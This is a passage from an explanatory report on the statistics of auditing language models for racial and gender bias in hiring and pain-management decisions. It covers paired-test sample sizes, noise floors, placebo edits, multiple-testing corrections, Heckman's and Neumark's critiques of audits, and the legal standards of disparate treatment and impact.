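pairs = [1.96√q + 0.84√(q − g²)]² ÷ g²

In GPT-3.5's results, 5.8 per cent of pairs were discordant. At that rate, detecting a gap of 2 points takes about 1,140 pairs, or 2,280 answers instead of 19,600.

This comparison exaggerates the benefit of pairing, because GPT-3.5 accepted 91 per cent of candidates. At that rate, an unpaired study would need only about 3,200 applications per group. A model that accepted half of its candidates would probably also produce more discordant pairs. The saving is still large, but closer to threefold than ninefold.

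The discordant share varies greatly between models, so an auditor should estimate it in a pilot study. The first three rows of the table use the shares that Gao and colleagues found.

| Model | Discordant pairs | Pairs needed to detect a 2-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.3% | 440 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 5.8% | 1,140 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.2% | 2,970 |
| Hypothetical model whose answers to the two versions are unrelated | 50% | 9,800 |

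In the last row, the model accepts half of all candidates, and its answer to one version of an application doesn't help predict its answer to the other, so pairing doesn't reduce the amount of data needed. This can happen when every application is borderline and the model's decisions are close to random. Pairing removes the effect of differences in strength between applications, so it helps little when those differences have little effect on the decisions.

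Adding many clear-cut applications can increase the number of pairs an auditor needs. If 80 per cent of GPT-3.5's candidates were so strong or so weak that no name could change the decision, the whole 2-point gap would come from the remaining 20 per cent. Among these borderline candidates, the gap would be 10 points and 29 per cent of pairs would be discordant. An auditor who tested only them would need about 225 pairs instead of 1,140, but the result would describe only borderline candidates.

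Smaller gaps quickly become expensive. At GPT-3.5's discordant share, detecting a gap of 1 point takes about 4,550 pairs. The same reasoning gives a study's detection floor:

detection floor = 2.80 × standard error

where 2.80 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. With 24,024 pairs, the floor for GPT-3.5 was about 0.44 points. For ratings, the standard error is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. If s is half a point on a five-point scale, detecting a difference of 0.05 points takes 784 pairs.

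All these figures assume that the pairs are independent. In most audits they are not, because researchers reuse the same names and profiles.

### Why more prompts don't replace more names

Suppose an auditor tests a group with five names and runs 1,000 prompts with each. The 5,000 answers give a precise estimate for those five names. But if the model responds unusually to one of them, running more prompts only measures that quirk more exactly. To generalise to other names from the group, the auditor has to allow for the similarity between answers to the same name:

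effective number of answers = N ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

N is the total number of answers, and m is the number per name. The within-name correlation, ρ, is the proportion of variation in the answers that comes from differences between names. If ρ is 0.01, the 5,000 answers provide about as much information as 455 independent ones.

| Names | Prompts per name | Total answers | Worth, if ρ is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
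| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 455 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 2,510 |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 4,590 |

If answers for the same name have a correlation of 0.01, five names can never provide the equivalent of more than 500 independent answers, however many prompts the auditor uses. For a model that says "yes" half the time, this correlation means that the rates of "yes" for different names in the group have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the standard deviation were only 1 point, 5,000 answers from the five names would be equivalent to about 3,570 independent ones. An auditor can estimate the correlation only by testing several names.

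The same problem arises with profiles and occupations. A thousand stories about engineers show little about how the model portrays plumbers. Researchers who send fictitious applications to employers also have to vary their materials. *Technical Aspects of Correspondence Studies* (Lahey and Beasley, 2016) discusses solutions to what it calls the limited template problem.

Researchers can check for such dependence by resampling whole groups of related answers. Gao and colleagues used each job posting for four pairs of candidates, so they resampled postings instead of single pairs. Their interval was 1.82 to 2.43 points, the same as the simple formula gives, so reusing postings added almost no uncertainty. But they also reused names, which resampling postings doesn't account for. The interval therefore applies to the names on their lists, and the uncertainty for other distinctively Black and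 white names could be larger.

A single name can affect an audit's results. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave models the same medical cases with patients of four races and both sexes. They compared every group with white men, whom they named Greg Baker or Todd Walsh. One model, Gemma 3, rated the other patients' pain 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's on average, but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If they had used only Greg Baker, Gemma 3 would have seemed to rate the other patients' pain noticeably higher than white men's. Young and Matthews did not test the difference between the two names, so they treat the name's effect as a hypothesis.

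The first study also had too few cases. Each comparison used 30 or 60 pairs, but they all came from the same six cases. A safer analysis averages the paired differences within each case and treats the six averages as the data. If a patient's identity makes no difference, each average is equally likely to be positive or negative, which gives 2⁶, or 64, possible patterns of signs. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/64, or 0.031. That is too large to remain significant after a correction for testing seven groups, even if the model had treated one group worse in every case.

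### How often a model changes its own answer

Changing a patient's race in the prompt may change 10 per cent of a model's decisions, but some of those decisions could have changed anyway. The noise floor, the rate at which answers change when the same prompt is repeated, shows how many.

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often six models, making a series of decisions about invented patients, decided differently when given the same case again. They ran 16 cases ten times each on their main model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and its decisions differed in 8.7 per cent of comparisons between runs of the same case. The rate was 2.2 per cent for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9 per cent for advising caution with controlled drugs, for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across the six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 per cent, and neither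 a model's developer nor its known size predicted it.

The noise came from a minority of decisions. Of the main model's 96 combinations of case and decision, 75 came out the same in all ten runs. A noise floor measured on only a few cases is therefore unreliable. An earlier test with four cases gave a floor of 13.6 per cent.

It is tempting to conclude that a model is fair if changing the group alters its decisions no more often than the noise floor. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why this is wrong. Suppose a model says "yes" to a case with probability p₁ for one group and p₂ for the other. If the auditor draws one answer for each version, then

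expected discordant share = average of the two noise floors + (p₁ − p₂)²

The noise floor for each version is 2p(1 − p). If p₁ is 50 per cent and p₂ is 60 per cent, the floors are 50 and 48 per cent. The expected discordant share is the average of the floors plus the square of the gap between p₁ and p₂, or 49 + 1 = 50 per cent, so a gap of 10 percentage points adds only one point. An auditor who measured the floor only for the first group would find 50 per cent for both the floor and the discordant share, and would see no sign of a difference.

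The signed gap, (b − c)/n, avoids this weakness because random changes cancel out on average, so its expected value is the full 10 points. McNemar's test remains valid for a noisy model, although opposite biases in different cases can still cancel out.

Researchers can reduce the noise by setting the temperature to zero or taking the majority of several answers, but doing so may change what they are auditing. At temperature zero, three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer always repeated their answers. The fourth still varied slightly, as did another model they used online. Taking the majority of five answers cut the main model's noise by 39 per cent, with a confidence interval from 18 to 64 per cent. If the company using the model samples a single answer at an ordinary temperature, these tests measure a different system from the one it uses. An auditor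 should measure both the floor and the gap at the company's settings.

The floor and the group comparison also have to use the same kind of randomness. Many systems let a researcher set a seed, a number that fixes the random picks. In the pain study, Ministral 3 changed its decision about strong opioids in 16.0 per cent of comparisons when Young and Matthews kept the patient's name and changed the seed. When they changed the patient's identity and kept the seed, the decision changed in only 8.6 per cent of comparisons. Subtracting the 16.0 per cent floor from that figure would give identity a negative effect. When they changed both, the decision changed in 18.9 per cent of comparisons, and this is the figure that can fairly be compared with 16.0.

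The noise baseline must also use as many scores as there are groups, because the range of a set of random scores tends to widen as more are added. Morla and colleagues originally compared the range of a profile's scores under six names with the difference between two runs of the same prompt. The range was about 2.4 times as large, which they took for a substantial disparity. If the scores follow a normal distribution, however, the range of six is 2.25 times as wide on average as the difference between two, even when the names have no effect. They corrected the mistake by comparing the six-name range with the range that noise alone would produce across six answers.

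### Checking sensitivity with placebo edits

A researcher can test how the model reacts to a change that should be irrelevant by making placebo edits, such as replacing a name with another from the same group or adding a typing error. Rerunning the same prompt doesn't show this. If the placebo edits change the decision as often as a change of race does, the model may be sensitive to small changes in general.

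*Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on four embedding models that ranked résumés by how well they matched a job posting. The researchers edited the five top-ranked résumés and recorded how many dropped out of the top five. When they changed the race or gender that the name signalled, an average of 45.75 per cent dropped out, but swapping a name for another from the same group had a similar effect. With Mistral's model, replacing line breaks with spaces pushed out 72.76 per cent of the top five.

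Measuring the noise floor would not have revealed this problem. An embedding model does no random sampling, so it should give an unchanged résumé almost the same score every time, and its noise floor is close to zero. A change in spacing can still reorder the candidates.

Part of the effect comes from the measure itself. The résumés in the top five are there partly because their name and layout happened to score well, so almost any edit is likely to lower their scores. The candidates just below may also have nearly equal scores, in which case a small drop is enough to push a résumé out of the top five. Both explanations apply to racial and placebo edits alike, so an auditor needs both kinds of edit.

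The models could still be biased despite the placebo results, because overall dropout rates don't separate male-to-female changes from female-to-male ones. With Mistral's model, 63.28 per cent of the top-five résumés dropped out when a male name became female, but only 27.93 per cent did when a female name became male. General sensitivity to edits would not by itself explain this difference. Seshadri and colleagues found that the other three models were more sensitive to female-to-male changes. A model can be both fragile and biased, so the auditor should compare the two directions as well as overall rates.

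### Testing many groups and models at once

An audit of several groups, models and decisions can involve hundreds of tests. If nothing is biased and the tests are independent, 20 tests at the 5 per cent level have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. Researchers therefore use a stricter threshold when they run many tests.

The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0036 for the 14 models that Gao and colleagues audited. The Holm correction is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests. If that p-value passes, the next smallest has to be below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one fails. Both methods limit the chance of even one false alarm. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which Vohra and Ravikiran applied to their 36 comparisons, instead limits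 the expected proportion of false alarms among the significant results.

The result also depends on which tests the researcher corrects together. In a second, larger study, Young and Matthews tested 24 configurations of 17 models, where a configuration is a model with particular settings. They added 50 cases written by a clinician and made 1,386 comparisons between white men and other groups. None was significant when they corrected all the comparisons together with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, but six were when they applied the Holm correction separately to each set of seven groups. All six favoured Black patients, whom the models either rated as having more pain or offered an opioid more often.

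These findings are compatible. The strongest result had a Holm-corrected p-value of 0.005, so its original p-value was about 0.0007. That is small for one of seven tests but unremarkable among 1,386, where about 20 results would have had to be that small for it to pass. A hospital considering one of these models might reasonably look at the seven comparisons for that model, while a researcher who searches the whole table for the most striking result should correct for every test in it.

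Researchers have to choose which tests to correct together before they see the results, or they could pick the grouping that gives the findings they want. Morla and colleagues report that they changed their grouping because the original plan would have counted some data twice. Four results were significant under the new rule, while six would have been under the original rule and three under a stricter correction. The researchers disclosed all three figures, so readers can judge how much the findings depend on the change.

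Comparisons that share a reference group are not independent. If a model happens to give white men an unusually low rating, all seven other groups will appear to be rated higher, so seven differences in the same direction are much weaker evidence than seven independent results.

### Showing that a difference is small

A non-significant result may mean that there is no important difference, or that the study was too small to find one. An equivalence test, which checks whether the 90 per cent confidence interval fits within a chosen margin, can distinguish between the two cases.

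Showing that a gap is within a given margin takes slightly more data than detecting a gap the size of that margin. If the true gap is zero and 5.8 per cent of pairs are discordant, an auditor needs about 1,240 pairs to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the gap is within 2 percentage points. For a margin of 1 percentage point, the auditor needs nearly 5,000 pairs.

The pain study illustrates both kinds of null result. In the first study, Young and Matthews had four models rate each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and choose a type of painkiller. They signalled the patient's identity with an explicit label in one test and with a name in another. No difference between groups was significant after correction, either in pain ratings or in the choice of strong opioids.

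There was good evidence that any differences in pain ratings were small. Every difference was equivalent to zero within a margin of 1 point, and in the second study's 50 clinician-written cases, 237 of 238 differences were within a quarter of a point. Young and Matthews chose the 1-point margin because a change of about 2 points is clinically important to a patient. They acknowledge that this margin is generous, since the 2-point figure comes from changes within individual patients with chronic pain, not from differences between groups.

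The first study's results for opioids were compatible with much larger biases. Once the researchers treated the six cases as the data, the confidence intervals extended as far as 25 percentage points below zero and 20 points above it. The paper cites a study of human patients in emergency departments, where 45 per cent of women and 56 per cent of men received an opioid despite similar pain scores. The widest intervals include a gap of that size, so the first study could not rule one out in the models.

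Calculations that treated the pairs as independent had given lower detection floors for opioids, between 4 and 14 points. Those floors apply only to the same six cases and don't include the uncertainty about how the models would treat other patients.

The second study narrowed the range of possible differences in opioid offers but did not rule out differences above 10 points. Of the 238 differences in how often the models offered an opioid in the clinician-written cases, 229 were equivalent to zero within 10 points. Including all 238 required a margin of 16.3 points. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on these cases also offered white men an opioid at least 95 per cent of the time. Those configurations could not have offered another group an opioid more than 5 points more often, so the small differences are partly a result of the cases and the question.

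An outcome can also vary too little to show bias. In a pilot test, the case descriptions included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models copied that number every time instead of assessing the pain, so their ratings were identical across groups. Young and Matthews removed the ratings before the main study, but one model, Llama 3.2, still gave each case the same pain rating for every patient. Its decisions about opioids did vary.

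A result can be statistically significant but too small to matter. Under one setting, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rated Black men's pain 0.147 points higher than white men's. This difference was significant after the Holm correction for that model but well within the 1-point margin. Reporting the gap with its confidence interval lets readers apply their own margin if they disagree about what size of difference matters.

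## What a difference between matched inputs establishes

If résumés differ only in the applicants' names, and a model advances more applicants with one set of names than with another, the names caused the difference, provided the sample is large enough to rule out chance. Critics of matched audits mostly accept this but dispute whether an effect of names shows discrimination. An audit that finds no effect doesn't show that the model is unbiased, because a model can ignore names and still respond to other signs of group membership.

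### Equal averages and unequal spread

Heckman and Siegelman raised a statistical objection to audits in 1993, and Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, concluded that audits can find discrimination where none exists and hide it where it does. The argument was about employers, but it applies to any evaluator that approves cases above a threshold.

A résumé leaves much unsaid, so an employer has to guess at the rest. Suppose an employer believes that two groups are equally good on average in these unseen qualities, but that one group varies more. If the unseen qualities follow a normal distribution, then

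pass rate = Φ[(q − c) ÷ σ]

where q is the quality of the profile, c is the threshold, σ is the spread (standard deviation) of the unseen qualities in that group, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. The table compares spreads of 1 and 1.2. The last column shows a group with a spread of 1 whose members also lose 0.2 units because the employer discriminates against them.

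| Profile's quality relative to the threshold | Spread of 1 | Spread of 1.2 | Spread of 1, with a penalty of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units below | 2.3% | 4.8% | 1.4% |
| 1 unit below | 15.9% | 20.2% | 11.5% |
| At the threshold | 50.0% | 50.0% | 42.1% |
| 1 unit above | 84.1% | 79.8% | 78.8% |
| 2 units above | 97.7% | 95.2% | 96.4% |

The employer passes a weak profile only if the guess about its unseen qualities is very high, and fails a strong one only if the guess is very low. Very high and very low values are both more common in the more varied group. An audit would therefore seem to show that the employer favours that group if the résumés were weak, and disfavours it if they were strong. An auditor who tested only profiles one unit above the threshold could hardly distinguish the wider spread from the penalty, because the pass rates are 79.8 and 78.8 per cent.

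Heckman applied this reasoning to audits in which pairs of Black and white testers applied for jobs. In Chicago, employers treated both testers alike in 86 per cent of 197 audits. Only the white tester got the job in 9.6 per cent, and only the Black tester in 4.5 per cent. In Washington, employers treated both alike in 75 per cent of 241 audits. Only the white tester got the job in 19.1 per cent, and only the Black tester in 5.8 per cent. In Denver, employers favoured the Black tester more often than the white tester. Heckman saw only a slight preference for white applicants in these figures, and argued that even this might result from the level of qualifications the researchers had given the testers.

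### Neumark's correction

Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, replied that nobody knew how the testers' qualifications compared with those of ordinary applicants, or which group varied more in its unseen qualities. Heckman's explanation was possible, but the data could not confirm it. Neumark then showed how researchers could test for the problem by varying the quality of the résumés.

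The method works because a wider spread makes visible qualifications matter less. In the table, moving from one unit below the threshold to one unit above raises the pass rate by about 68 points for the group with a spread of 1, but by only about 60 points for the group with a spread of 1.2. To recover the spread, a researcher converts each pass rate back into the value of Φ's input that produces it:

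| Group | Input, 1 unit below | Input, 1 unit above | Distance | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of 1 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Spread of 1.2 | −0.83 | 0.83 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Spread of 1, with a penalty | −1.20 | 0.80 | 2.00 | −0.2 |

The relative spread is 2.00 divided by 1.67, or 1.2. The second group's midpoint is zero, so that group faces no penalty. The third group has the same distance as the first and therefore the same spread, and its midpoint shows a penalty of 0.2.

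For real data, Neumark uses a heteroskedastic probit, a regression that allows the spread of unseen qualities to differ between groups. It assumes that employers apply a threshold, that the unseen qualities are normally distributed, and that employers value a given qualification equally in both groups. The last assumption fails if, for example, an employer gives Black applicants less credit for a degree. A study that varies several qualifications can partly test this assumption, because a difference in spread should shrink the effects of all the qualifications by the same proportion.

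Neumark reanalysed Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, whose résumés varied in quality. The ordinary analysis put the callback rate for Black applicants 3.0 percentage points below the rate for white applicants. In the new analysis, employers' lower valuation of Black applicants reduced their callback rate by 5.4 to 8.6 points, depending on the specification, while a wider spread in their unobserved qualities raised it by 2.8 to 6.2 points. Discrimination therefore looked larger than the raw gap. But these estimates were imprecise. The spread for Black applicants was 1.15 to 1.37 times that for white applicants, which was never significantly different from 1, and the valuation effect was significant at the 5 per cent level in only one of the four main specifications.

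In *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, Neumark and Rich (2019) applied the correction to ten field studies. The findings of discrimination in housing were robust to the correction, but in the labour market just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. A loss of significance is weak evidence that discrimination was absent, because the correction adds uncertainty. In Neumark's reanalysis, the standard error was about 0.6 points for the ordinary gap and about 4 points for the valuation effect.

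### Varying the quality of profiles given to a model

A language model's yes-or-no answers could show the same pattern. Its answers might vary more for one group, or each qualification might count for less in one group. An auditor can test this more thoroughly than a field researcher can, by submitting every profile at several quality levels under every name and plotting the pass rates. If one group has a lower pass rate at every level, the result looks like a penalty against that group, but if the plotted lines cross, the model is responding to qualifications differently in the two groups.

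The plot requires no assumption about normal distributions. But it can't show why the lines cross, because a wider spread and less credit for qualifications both flatten a group's line. The auditor still needs an assumption like Neumark's to choose between these explanations.

When an employer wants to know how the model will treat its own applicants, the auditor can weight the gap at each quality level by the share of applicants at that level. If 80 per cent of applicants are one unit below the threshold in the first table and 20 per cent are one unit above it, the group with the wider spread has an overall advantage of about 2.6 points. Testing only strong profiles would have shown a disadvantage of about 4 points.

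Salaries and numerical ratings largely avoid the problem. If a model's judgements of two groups have equal averages but different spreads, the average salaries will still be equal. The problem returns when someone uses a cut-off to turn the ratings into decisions.

There is also disagreement about whether a gap caused only by a difference in spread is discrimination. Neumark thinks it is largely an artefact of giving all the fictitious applicants similar qualifications, and knows of no legal literature that treats it as discriminatory. But an applicant whose résumé would have passed under another name has still lost an interview because of the name. Heckman's objection shows that a gap measured at one level of quality may not hold at another, but not that the gap at the tested level is unreal.

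### Whether race can change while everything else stays the same

Some statisticians say that race can't be a cause in an experiment because nobody can assign a person a different race. The legal scholar Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, sets this practical difficulty aside. Researchers can change the signs of race, as they do in audits. The comedian Eddie Murphy did the same in a 1984 sketch, in which he went around New York made up as a white man.

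Kohler-Hausmann objects that race is more than its signs. Slavery, segregation and immigration law created the racial categories that Americans use, and these categories affect how people interpret everything else about a person. Two applicants with the same record and different races are therefore not identical people with one feature changed.

Changing the race named on a résumé can change what else the résumé implies about the applicant. Suppose an applicant has been president of a Black students' association. If an auditor replaces "Black" with "white", the new line doesn't describe the same activity by someone of another race, and many readers would draw quite different conclusions about the applicant. Changing a college or neighbourhood can cause the same problem in a milder form.

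Kohler-Hausmann concludes that discrimination is a "thick ethical concept", meaning that the word both describes and judges an action, as "cruel" does. A researcher can't identify discrimination from cause and effect alone. They also need an account of what race is and what fair treatment requires.

One common defence, which Greiner and Rubin proposed in 2011, is that an audit changes the decision-maker's perception of race, not the applicant's race. Sen and Wasow suggested in 2016 that researchers treat race as a bundle of elements, such as name, dialect and neighbourhood, and study the elements they can vary.

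Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, argue that researchers rarely specify what a perception of race contains. If the name Jamal leads an evaluator to assume a poorer background, that assumption could be part of perceiving race or a separate factor. If it is part of the perception, matching the names on class removes some of the effect the researcher wanted to measure, but if it is separate, failing to match them mixes the effects of race and class. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say researchers often settle this question by their own view of what is unfair, yet present the result as a neutral measurement. They want researchers to state and defend these assumptions, not to stop running experiments on discrimination.

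An auditor who reports only how the changed words affect a language model's output needs no theory of race or of what the model perceives. To call that effect discrimination, the auditor needs a further premise, such as that a person's name doesn't predict how well they will do the job. This is easy to defend for names but harder for a club membership or a second language, so the objection is stronger against audits that use these more informative cues.

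### What an audit of names can miss

An audit that changes only names leaves the rest of the résumé untested. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, cite a 2018 report that an internal recruiting tool at Amazon had learned to penalise résumés containing the word "women's". If the tool ignored first names, an audit of names would have missed this bias.

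Proxy discrimination is the use of a detail that stands in for group membership. Colleges, activities and phrasing can all serve as proxies, and they remain after names are removed. Gaebler and colleagues could still predict race and gender from applications they had blinded, so they warn that a null result on names provides only "limited assurances". In the experiment by Keita and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini responded to gendered wording, which an audit of names, titles and pronouns alone would have missed.

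An auditor can add such cues to the test, but not every applicant displays them. Keita and colleagues cite research showing that some minority applicants remove or reword memberships that reveal their background. A test that uses an ethnic association as its cue provides little evidence of how the model treats those applicants.

Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, tried to measure several routes at once. They generated 60,884 résumés for five occupations from US population statistics, so that education, experience, state and names varied with gender, race and age roughly as they do among real workers. Eight set-ups, four with text and four with images of résumés, scored each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100. The researchers then divided the effect of gender or race on the scores:

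total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

The study counted education and experience as qualifications, and name and state as proxies. It estimated the effect through qualifications as the change in men's scores if their education and experience followed the pattern for women while the proxies stayed the same. It estimated the effect through proxies in the corresponding way. A matched audit of names can't measure the effect through qualifications, because it gives both groups the same qualifications.

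Both routes had a significant effect in 53 of the 120 combinations of occupation, format, characteristic and model. In six combinations, the direct effect and the combined effect through qualifications and proxies went in opposite directions and largely cancelled out, so a comparison of average scores would have found almost no difference. In another six, only the route through proxies was significant. These last six results could be due to chance, since 120 tests at the 5 per cent level would produce about six false alarms even if there were no effect.

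Yu and colleagues put the most stress on their finding of a direct effect in 49 of the 80 combinations without a photograph, although these résumés never stated gender or race. This result is also the hardest to interpret. They explain that a model can infer the characteristic from names or other details, but an effect that depends on a name should count as an effect through a proxy, not a direct one. The statistical method merges variables with many values into broader categories, so the "direct" part may include some information from individual names. Yu and colleagues have not yet tested whether their method recovers a bias deliberately built into a model.

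The dataset also handles race less realistically than gender. Yu and colleagues drew first names by gender and age only and used surnames to signal race, so a model that penalised distinctively Black first names could go undetected.

Dividing the effect doesn't avoid Kohler-Hausmann's question either. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) explains that these methods still switch race on and off in a causal diagram, then keep the effects that run along paths deemed fair. Someone has to decide that experience is a fair path and address is not. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the right division depends on the job and the country.

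### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US employment law makes a similar distinction. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but disproportionately disadvantages one group. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers both. In a disparate impact case, the plaintiff first shows a difference in outcomes, and the employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business.

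A matched gap is mainly evidence of disparate treatment, because only the signal of group membership differs between the inputs. Neumark notes that US courts allow organisations to bring discrimination claims based on their own audits. Such evidence would be less useful if the audit tested a different model or prompt from the one the employer used. The legal meaning of a matched gap is also contested. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) points to a recent Supreme Court decision that relies on a causal idea of discrimination, while Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think equating disparate treatment with the effect of perceived race is a mistake.

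A gap is a problem whichever group it favors. Gao and colleagues argue that the newer models' preference for Black and female names fails the requirement of equal treatment, just as the older preference for white and male names did.

Impact ratios are relevant to disparate impact. US federal guidelines of 1978 set the warning level for these ratios at 80 per cent, which is known as the four-fifths rule. Because the rule uses a ratio, whether a given gap passes depends heavily on how selective the employer is. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 accepted about 92 per cent of white-named candidates and 90 per cent of Black-named ones, a ratio of 0.98. If a system that accepted 10 per cent of white-named candidates had the same gap of 2.12 points, its ratio would be 0.79 and it would fail.

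Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, apply the four-fifths threshold to matched résumés, so a model passes if at least 80 per cent of shortlisted candidates stay on the shortlist after a cue is changed. This threshold is too lenient for matched data. A ratio of 0.85 among real applicants might reflect different qualifications, but matched résumés differ only in the cue. A model that dropped 15 per cent of shortlisted candidates when their names became female would therefore pass despite a serious bias.

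Correcting one measure can also worsen the other. If a model ignores names but requires experience that fewer women than men have, an employer could raise the impact ratio by adding points to applications with female names. A matched audit would then find a gap in favour of women. If the job doesn't need that experience, the employer could instead drop the requirement, which would raise the ratio without creating a gap.

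### Rules for hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires employers to obtain an independent bias audit of the automated tools they use to classify or recommend candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each race and gender category, and the results must be public. The law doesn't require a matched audit, so an employer can comply without finding out whether a candidate's name affects its software's output.

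As Gaebler and colleagues point out, the law also doesn't require employers to do anything if an audit reveals a disparity, and it lets them decide whether it applies to them. Only nineteen audits linked to the law appeared in its first six months.

Courts may have more influence. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The judge did not decide whether the software discriminated. Gao and colleagues describe the case as the first to challenge algorithmic hiring decisions so broadly.

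The case also weakens another of Heckman's objections, that audits measure discrimination at the average firm, although applicants may find work at firms that don't discriminate. Gao and colleagues say that virtually all Fortune 500 companies use Workday's screening software. When many employers use the same system, an applicant it wrongly rejects at one firm may also be rejected at others.

The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk, so their providers will have to assess and monitor them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for recruitment systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

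## Testing whether a measure predicts harm

A bias measure has predictive validity if its scores forecast the outcome people want to avoid. A model that scores worse than another should also do more harm in use. Researchers test this by recording the score and the outcome for many cases and calculating the correlation between them.

Harm is hard to observe, so most studies measure a substitute, most often the model's behaviour on a second task. Other studies simulate selecting candidates, watch people make decisions with a model's advice, or analyse real conversations with chatbots.

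A correlation between a bias measure and harm can be calculated across models or across occupations within one model. A company choosing between models needs the first kind, because it needs to know whether the model with the better score does less harm. The second kind shows whether the occupations with the worst scores also have the worst outcomes, and it can be high even if the measure is no help in choosing a model. Suppose a model's bias scores for three occupations are 40, 10 and −30 on a test, and 4, 1 and −3 in use. The correlation is 1, although the bias in use is only a tenth as large.

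### Early tests of internal bias scores

Before chatbots, many language programs took word embeddings as their input, and researchers measured bias by checking which words lay close together. The most common score was the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). To compare career words with family words, for example, a researcher calculates for each word w

s(w) = average closeness to male words − average closeness to female words

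and then subtracts the total for the family words from the total for the career words. A positive result means that career words lie closer to male words than family words do.

Developers who reduced such scores assumed that programs built on the embeddings would become fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, knew of no research that had confirmed this, so they tested it. They trained embeddings in English and Spanish and made some versions more biased and others less biased, either by removing selected sentences from the training text or by changing the words' positions in the embedding directly. They then used each version to build programs that detect hate speech and, in English only, programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to.

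Across hundreds of trained models, WEAT had a moderately high correlation with the programs' bias in a few conditions, but no correlation or a negative one in most.

Part of the problem was that the intrinsic and extrinsic metrics often measured different biases. In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) point out that one WEAT word list concerns school subjects, while the pronoun test concerns occupations. A program could associate boys with mathematics without associating men with medicine. When Katô and Miyao took the words for the WEAT score from the test data, some correlations became moderate or high, but others stayed close to zero.

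The results were similar for early language models. Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, compared internal scores with bias in text generation and in the detection of toxic language. They used 19 models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. The 24 correlations they report for toxicity and sentiment ranged from −0.58 to 0.73, and 13 were negative.

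Matching an internal score to the outcomes again raised the correlation. Cao and colleagues replaced the score's pleasant and unpleasant words with words typical of non-toxic and toxic comments. Its average correlation with the three toxicity outcomes, across gender, race and religion, rose from 0.11 to 0.39. The highest single correlation was 0.91, for gender bias in generated text, but many of the others were still not statistically significant.

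In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) found that many bias scores for language models were incompatible with one another. The results depended heavily on the sentence templates, the chosen words and how researchers extracted the embeddings. They recommended avoiding scores based on embeddings and testing fairness in the tasks the models are used for.

### From short tests to stories

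A test based on a model's output might predict harm better than an internal score. Lum and colleagues examined this with a simple test of gender and occupation. They gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and added up the probabilities it assigned to male and to female words as the next word. They compared the results with the counts from bedtime stories, user profiles and paragraphs for language learners.

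The latest version of the study, from July 2025, covers nine models. The short test requires next-word probabilities, which were not available for GPT-4 and Mixtral, so the comparison with that test uses the other seven. The table shows the rank correlations, which measure how similarly the short test and the longer task rank the models.

| Longer task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
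| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Language exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average correlation is 0.12, and no metric or task has consistently positive correlations. The 2024 version of the study reached the same conclusion with a different short test for stereotypes.

However, seven models are too few to rule out a useful relationship. A rank correlation across seven cases must reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. For a single correlation of 0.12, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.7 to 0.8. The nine correlations together are more informative than one, but they all come from the same seven models, so they aren't nine separate studies.

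Lum and colleagues also asked whether the short test could at least identify the least biased model. Its choices matched none of the nine results from the longer tasks, but random choices among seven models would also miss all nine about a quarter of the time. Their rule for choosing the least biased model is also questionable, because for skew and the stereotype score it favored the most negative value, although the ideal is zero. A model that wrote only about women would have a skew of −1 and count as the least biased.

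Random error in the scores can also weaken a correlation. If reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences between models, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the measure × reliability of the outcome)

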